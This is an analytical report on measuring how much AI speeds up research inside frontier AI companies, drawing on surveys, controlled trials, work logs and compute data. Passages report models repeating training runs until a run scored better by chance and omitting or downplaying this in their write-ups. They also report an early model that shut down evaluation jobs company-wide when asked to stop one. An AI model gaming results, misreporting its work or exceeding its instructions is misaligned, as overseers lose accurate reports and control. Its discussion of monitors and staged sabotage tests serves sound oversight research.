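On these numbers, progress doubles at a labour speed-up of about 5.3. This is higher than Kwa's 3.5 because Kwa stopped after the first step. Greenblatt said a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at about eight, which is still far below forty.

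Greenblatt's exponent is a guess, as he says himself, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The rest of his formula then gives these results:

| Exponent on labour | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

With an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold speed-up would already have more than doubled Anthropic's progress. The company's fortyfold requirement implies an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below the range Greenblatt finds plausible. A fixed chip supply that is very hard to work around could produce a similar result. So Anthropic's estimate isn't absurd, but it needs an argument the company hasn't made public.

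Greenblatt also doubted the fourfold figure. He guessed that Anthropic's serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, which by his formula would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. He thought the company was probably overstating its uplift and understating how much such an uplift would speed up progress. These errors would have opposite effects on the estimate of progress, so he and Anthropic could both conclude that progress hadn't doubled.

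They may also have meant different things by uplift. Greenblatt allowed that if the survey captured little more than a general impression, progress might well not double until the survey average reached forty. Anthropic later described a March poll in which the median respondent reported about four times as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude work like the 800 fixes. The company still expected that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

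Later estimates were higher than Greenblatt expected, and they fit badly with a fortyfold requirement. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's August risk report put the company's central estimate just below twofold, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR's central estimate in November was about two, although part of that may have causes other than AI. If Anthropic's August estimate is of the same quantity as in April, it seems much more likely that the April conversion was too pessimistic than that uplift grew enormously in four months.

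### Acceleration without AI researchers

None of these formulas requires a model to carry out a research project alone. In the simple model with equal exponents, labour has to become four times faster to double the rate of progress. A company would reach that if six-sevenths of its researchers' work became eight times faster and people did the remaining seventh at their old speed. People could still choose every idea and judge every result as part of that seventh.

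In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka argues that a company can speed up its researchers without training a model to have good research taste. Companies don't yet know how to train for taste, he says, because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. But a model can turn instructions into code, run experiments and fix small faults, look for bugs, spot odd patterns in data, and warn researchers when a training run goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time and are easier to train for, because some have clear measures of success and for others the company can collect training data by recording its own staff at their keyboards. If companies are doing this, tests of whether AI can do research alone will be a poor guide to how fast their research is progressing.

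Two tests from later in 2026 measured that kind of independence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a new method for post-training, the later stages of training that refine a model's abilities. Their results were compared with a recent method, developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen this method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

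Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this and excluding improvements from repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up and Sol left it out, so a person would have to check everything they produced.

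In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more open-ended task, using the research questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting data changes that make a model for tables unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agent's two papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference. They gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

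The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators asked beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. They also proposed ideas much like the authors' own first ones, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had a similar outcome.

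This is good evidence that a company couldn't hand whole projects to the models of mid-2026 and get usable research back. Many forecasts of runaway progress assume that AI research will work this way. The sample is small, with only two papers and one training method, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, but the results weren't close.

The two tests don't show that the same models are of little use to a researcher. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments but gives up on good ideas too early might do very well with someone who checks on it twice a day and tells it to keep going. Neither test allowed for that kind of help, and Paleka is right on this point.

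His title goes too far, however. People still have to do whatever models can't, and under Amdahl's law that remaining work limits the speed-up. If choosing ideas and judging results take up half of the work, labour can speed up at most twofold, however good models become at the rest. Epoch's results also count against the assumption that models can take over once a person has supplied the idea. In further runs, models that had memorised the human method, or were given the paper describing it, still couldn't match its result. Kirgis and colleagues found the engineering much less of a problem, so the difficulty may depend a lot on what the agent has to build.

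A model is much more likely to succeed when it has a score to aim for. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

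The most important unknown in the argument is probably how much research at a frontier company looks like this, and how much looks like the open-ended questions of Kirgis and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It also thinks Claude is already good at this. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick gains wherever results are easy to verify, but don't think they will lead to explosive progress.

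In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged it unlikely by default that a model could dramatically accelerate progress without being able to replace many senior researchers, since so much talent and compute already goes into improving models. Later evidence counts against that judgement. By November, METR tentatively attributed most of a roughly twofold acceleration to AI, only weeks after Epoch had found models far from able to automate AI research. As Lorica notes, METR's estimate mainly concerns well-defined tasks, which is where Kapoor and Narayanan expected progress to be quick.

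## Asking staff and running controlled trials

To estimate how much AI speeds up research progress, a company first has to measure how much AI raises productivity. It can ask its staff how much AI helps them, or it can run a controlled trial that randomly assigns when they may use AI. A survey is quick and cheap, but it relies on people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. A trial measures the effect instead, but it works only if people agree to do some of their work without AI, and by early 2026 many were unwilling to.

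### Three surveys at Anthropic

Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible. They suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. A company could also compare teams to check whether AI helps its safety researchers as much as it helps the people who train its models.

Anthropic has asked its staff about both uplift and replacement. It asked about replacement because, when it assessed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a model would cross its AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. The table shows the answers before any follow-up. A productivity gain of 100% means twice as much output.

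| Model | Who answered | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | None said it had crossed the threshold; 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 staff with a wider mix of jobs | 2 said already, 3 said likely within three months, 11 said unlikely | Median 100%, mean 152% |
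| Mythos Preview | 18 staff | 1 said already, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | About fourfold output, from a separate poll |

For its survey on Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 people who used Claude Code most. Participants tested the model on their own research tasks for more than two hours before answering. Anthropic would count the survey as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median productivity boost was below threefold. The median was twofold, so Opus 4.5 met the condition. The mean was 3.2-fold, so using the mean instead would have reversed the result. The median was a sensible choice because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot.

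Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, which would make the uplift figure too high for the company as a whole. Anthropic therefore included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance in its Opus 4.6 sample, but people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The mean gain fell, almost certainly because the sample had changed and not because the newer model was less useful. Each person's own comparison of the models is more informative. Nobody thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

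Five of the 16 initially thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of work on its scaffold and tools. Anthropic contacted all five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore counted none of the 16 as believing that the model met the threshold.

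Anthropic suspected that such conversations would lower the numbers again for Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold them. In the first answers, five of 16 people gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance and five of 18 gave Mythos Preview the same, even though Mythos Preview was much stronger on the company's research tests. Samples this small could easily miss a real change in opinion. People may also have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher as they watched models take over the easier parts of the job.

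The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a larger group, which according to METR was 130 people polled on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic summarised their answers with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. Redwood Research complained that the company had published neither the question nor how long people spent on it. The poll compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, while the system cards for the earlier models don't state a baseline. A twofold median in February and a fourfold geometric mean in April are therefore poor evidence that uplift doubled in two months.

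### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, using AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey was not strong enough evidence for this claim.

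The answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher would have ticked the same box as a person who thought it was impossible. Sixteen such answers don't establish that a risk is very low, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

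The survey's wording may also have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Its title named ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic associated with the threshold, and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that their answers were a main input for ruling ASL-4 out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had wrongly ticked "unlikely" would have had no chance to reconsider. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It rated both the framing and the follow-up as minor problems, though both would make the model look less capable than staff believed it was.

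METR also treated the small number of respondents as a minor problem. If Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had firmly said no, up to 17% of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A larger sample would lower that upper limit but wouldn't fix the answer options or the wording.

Anthropic's risk report stated that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people the company contacted never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a conversation, and the sixteenth person's view was unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and dropped the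 point from an updated version of the review.

Even a flawless survey about replacing junior researchers with AI would not have ruled out AI greatly speeding up research without fully automating it. METR gave the example of AI doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results while people still chose the research direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, for reasons that had little to do with the survey. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on public sale for months without anyone credibly reporting that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful evidence, including an analysis of internal use and examples of the model's mistakes, but METR considered this insufficient without the outside evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the risk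 report alone.

METR's agreement was also narrow, covering only the risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR was uncertain whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low. It stated that the review did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer about a model like Opus 4.6, but that evidence doesn't exist for a model that only the company and a few partners have used.

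### Speed and value in METR's own survey

METR also published its own survey in May 2026, covering 349 technical workers who responded between February and April, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR wanted to separate two measures that people often confuse: speed, which is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, which is how much more useful a person's work is with AI. Speed rises more than value when people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

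The median answer for speed was a threefold increase. For value, METR asked in three ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2. It asked how many months people would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The answers in months and fractions should roughly be reciprocals, since someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value. But the answers differed noticeably, so any such figure depends partly on the wording of the question.

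In one version of METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group it examined. METR weakly favoured the explanation that its staff knew about past overestimates and had corrected for them. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

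Seven respondents answered at least two of the value questions with tenfold or more. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the average, but people who were getting a great deal done with AI may also have been too busy to reply.

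### What developers believed and what METR measured

Earlier trials show why METR distrusts self-reports. The simplest design gives everyone the same task and randomly assigns who may use AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 full-time Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?*. Those given three AI features finished a complex task in about 21% less time, although the margin of error was wide. This design allows a clean comparison, but the result depends on the task the researchers choose. Paradis and colleagues also warned against assuming that the effect of Google's tools in the summer of 2024 would hold for other tools or later years.

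For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks of their own choosing in mature software projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

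The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) already described it as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the coding agents of 2026 are very different tools. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured matters more now, because companies still ask their staff to estimate uplift. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

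The median respondent to METR's 2026 survey recalled that their uplift in March 2025 was 1.3, which is close to what the developers in the trial had believed and well above what METR had measured. The match may be a coincidence, since the survey asked different people and asked about value rather than speed. If today's respondents still overestimate by a factor of 1.5, their reported twofold uplift is really about 1.3, but there is no good reason to apply that correction automatically. The trial, which had 16 developers, is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. People may also find a large speed-up easier to judge than a small slowdown.

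### Why the follow-up trial failed

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. In February 2026, METR announced that it considered the results unreliable, mostly because of which developers took part and which tasks they worked on (METR, 2026).

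More developers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Those who declined because of the limit on AI use are the ones who expect the most from AI. If they are even partly right about their own work, the trial underestimates the average benefit.

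Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to 18 hours and three to two hours, so the total falls from 200 hours to 132, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%. The 34% figure is right for speed, but it may overstate the value of AI's help if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on each of those three tasks without AI.

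It is harder to tell in which direction other faults skew the results. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. If a developer finishes three tasks in an hour this way, each has taken an average of 20 minutes. Recording an hour for each would make AI look three times slower than it was, and recording only the few minutes spent typing instructions would make it look faster. Some developers also turned in work of a different quality when they used AI. If the code was worse, the time saving would overstate the benefit of AI, while if it came with extra tests and documentation, the time saving would understate it.

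Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they tended to give up on the longer tasks, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is, so the trial again underestimates the benefit of AI.

The data offer some support for the idea that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most, although no reanalysis can recover tasks that developers never submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were bad at judging how much. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speed-up of 25%, far below the twofold or threefold gains that people report in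 surveys.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. *Progress Report* (2026) said the new data suggested that recent models materially speed up developers. But a lower bound this close to zero is compatible with either a small or a very large benefit, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase since early 2025.

### Better surveys and trials inside a company

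Companies could improve their surveys with almost no effort. A company could ask the same people the same neutrally worded question about every new model, publish the wording, and report how long each person had used the model. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and putting the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge their colleagues' output more soberly than the colleagues do. It also suggests backing up the answers with a real choice. The median respondent to its survey claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. People might think harder about such a question if there was some chance they would lose access.

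Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and follow AI forecasting than an unbiased sample. Ideally, it would have an outside party run the survey the same way at every company. This preference for informed staff conflicts with METR's call for larger samples, but a company could survey a broad sample too and report the two groups separately. Informed staff can probably judge better what a fourfold uplift would mean, and a broad sample would probably show better how far the benefits have spread beyond enthusiasts.

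A company is well placed to run a trial because it can assign work to its employees and doesn't need volunteers. METR lists several designs that would reduce the selection problems. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, though the company would then have to choose tasks that represent its research. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would also help with this, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules.

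Controlled trials sacrifice more research output as AI improves. Suppose 50 researchers work without AI for two weeks. If AI normally doubles their output, the company loses 50 researcher-weeks of its usual work, and if AI quadruples it, the company loses 75. A company racing its rivals has little reason to accept that loss, especially when the uplift is large enough to worry about.

A less disruptive option would be to give a new model to a random half of the company's teams two weeks early, while the rest kept using the previous one. Someone who didn't know which teams had the new model would then judge the value of each team's work. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the company would have a result before release. However, the trial would measure only the gain over the previous model, and would understate that gain if teams shared code and ideas. It could also easily miss a small gain.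 In METR's follow-up, the confidence interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide, so a trial of that size could not detect a 5% speedup over the previous model.

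## Records of research work inside the companies

AI companies can learn something about AI's part in their research from their existing logs, which record what code staff merge, how long agents run and which jobs use the chips. The logs include people who would ignore a survey or refuse to work without AI for a trial, and collecting them doesn't take researchers away from their work. But the logs cover only what people and agents did, not what they would have done without AI. Estimating progress from counts of activity always requires further assumptions.

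### Fourteen measures

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures in four groups. They rate how feasible each one is and how sensitive its results would be for a company to share.

| Group | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on tests of AI research | High | Low |
| Experiments | Scores of AI alone, people alone and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate |
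| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
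| Operational records | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational records | Defects in AI's research output | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational records | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational figures | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
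| Organisational figures | Computing power by use | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational figures | Computing's share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisational figures | What AI systems have permission to do | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Several of these measures concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI's research work needs and how much it gets. For example, a company might record how often AI-written code and analyses turn out to have defects, and how closely a person had reviewed them. Chan and colleagues think the measures work best in combination. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while its work shows more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

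Companies would most readily share test results and staff opinions, but both have serious weaknesses as evidence of acceleration. Of the seven operational and organisational measures, only researchers' time is rated below moderate for sensitivity.

### Time, chips, money and permissions

A company would track researchers' time with software that recognises what is on their screens and sorts it into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and attending meetings. Instructing AI, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes would be separate categories. Chan and colleagues would count a large shift of time into the AI categories as strong evidence of automation.

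Time records could also help a company choose between different calculations of uplift. In the earlier example, researchers spend half their time coding, and Heron makes coding eight times as fast. If each project needs a fixed amount of code, coding falls from 50% of their time to 11%, and the uplift is 1.78. If they respond by writing much more code, coding might stay at 50%, and the uplift could be as high as 2.83. A company that had kept time records since before it used AI could see which case it was closer to.

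Someone still has to write and deploy the time-tracking software and address employees' privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues expect tracking to get easier as AI tools take it over. But software can't record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home, or measure how much more tiring an hour of checking AI-written code was than an hour of writing code. Researchers' use of time can also change because the company's priorities changed.

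A breakdown of computing power would show how much goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to evaluation, to serving customers, and to internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own staff. If internal inference grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research. If both grow together, the company may simply be getting bigger. Companies already plan their use of chips closely and lack only a way to label it. Chan and colleagues suggest one classifier for jobs submitted to the computing cluster and another for the logs of internal agents.

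OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Because researchers found other uses for most of the freed chips, anyone looking only at the total would have missed a major restriction.

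The capital share of spending is the simplest of the fourteen to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Companies already have the accounts and, according to Chan and colleagues, only need to calculate the capital share and report it. Interpreting it is harder, because the share can also rise when AI has taken over no more of the work. Suppose Heron's company spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If it spends another $2 billion on running agents, the share rises to 83%. If it instead doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, although people do as much of the research as before. Readers therefore need the breakdown of computing power to interpret the capital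 share.

An AI permission list sets out what AI systems may do and how much human approval they need for actions such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. A company that lets agents launch large training runs without approval has probably automated more of its research than one that doesn't, and it has more to oversee. Any company that uses agents already has to make these decisions, but to keep a list it would also need to define which actions matter, collect the rules from every team and update them as they change.

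Written permissions may not match practice, because staff can grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them. Agents can also do more than anyone meant to allow. For example, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, and it took down evaluation jobs across Anthropic.

### Epoch AI's task list and Anthropic's index

A company that wants to say how much of its research is done by AI has to decide what the research consists of. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI found it too coarse for AI research. The first task that O*NET lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

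Epoch's own list follows the research cycle through six categories:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering plans.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training, evaluations, hardware and the service that customers use.
- **Analyse:** experiments, models and outside work.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback and decisions.

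Each category has subcategories, which Epoch divides into tasks. "Run", for instance, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. Epoch also made finer divisions around research taste, because experts disagree about how soon AI will acquire it.

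Epoch then rated each task by how much of it AI does:

| Rating | Level | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
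| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above. At least 64% was therefore at "collaborates" (level 3), where a person still makes the decisions.

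IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic got these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July. It organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings. None of the work reached level 5. The share of work rated at the "leads" level had been below 1% in February.

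A rise from below 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, and a sample of actual work is much better evidence than a benchmark. But a small change in practice can move a lot of work up a level. If researchers stop joining the pieces themselves and start approving the finished result, a task goes from level 3 to level 4, even if this saves them only a few minutes. The share also depends on how much weight each task gets. A sample from logs and messages could contain many quick fixes and few decisions about what to train next, because such decisions are rarer and may leave less written trace.

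Another weakness is that one version of Claude rates the work of another, but checking these ratings takes little work. If people independently rated 300 randomly chosen tasks, they could estimate the share of tasks that Claude leads with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Bodkin and colleagues object that the "leads" level requires too little of people. A person can approve work without understanding it, so the same rating could cover both careful supervision and automatic approval. They propose that independent auditors ask staff to explain selected pieces of research without AI's help, and that work on a piece stop if nobody responsible for it can do so.

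Anthropic's figures on oversight are also hard to interpret. According to IT之家, a real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. Another system reviewed agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents seldom try anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses dangerous actions. A company could find out by staging sabotage attempts and counting how many the monitor catches, one of the experiments Chan and colleagues recommend.

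The company also published how it divided its computing power during one week in July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so these figures don't show how much of the company's effort goes to safety.

### Claude's share of the code

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code merged into production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because the code not credited to Claude includes some that other software generated automatically.

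The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024 suggests that Claude writes more than 80% of the code. If Claude wrote exactly 80%, each engineer would still be writing 1.6 times as much code as they used to merge. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be writing more code than before. If they were writing half as much, Claude's share would be about 94%.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to uplift. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand. If Claude takes over 80 of those lines, it writes 80% of the code, and the team has much more time for other work. If the team instead keeps writing its 100 lines and Claude adds 400 lines of optional tools, Claude still writes 80% of the code, but the team saves no time. In October 2025, Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably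 be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

Session logs are better evidence of whether the work succeeded. Anthropic had Claude judge whether coding sessions achieved what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that this would normally take two to three days. The company warns that the success rate also swings in the short term as people give Claude different problems.

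Anthropic also used its logs to test models' research judgement. It found 129 moments in sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

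These were moments when the researcher had already gone wrong, so their choice was easy to improve on. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a researcher would benefit from always following the model only if more than about two-thirds of their own choices were detours. The improvement from one model to the next is still informative, because every model was tested on the same moments.

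### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own figures on 6 September 2026 and announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of running time, added up over agents that often work in parallel and start further agents. The figure does not measure output, since six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a breakthrough. It would fall if a new model finished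 the same work in half the time.

The average may also be far from what most researchers do. If nine researchers each use one workday of agent time a day and the tenth uses 22, the group averages 3.1. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that use is very uneven. The median researcher went from modest use of agents at the start of the year to more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated both figures at the prices outside customers pay, so they also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

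OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI cautioned that its computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power could let each researcher run more experiments even without help from agents.

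OpenAI used Epoch's categories to sort the output of agents its researchers used. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, which are a poor unit for planning. A large program takes many thousands of tokens, while advice to cancel a training run might take fifty and matter more. A survey about major decisions would better show how much agents influence them.

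Some of the most convincing evidence is that OpenAI's researchers were posting fewer questions to one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knew, they weren't asking people elsewhere instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments also saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Unlike survey answers, these changes weren't meant to impress anyone, and they suggest that agents had eased a real bottleneck. OpenAI didn't estimate how much research time this saved.

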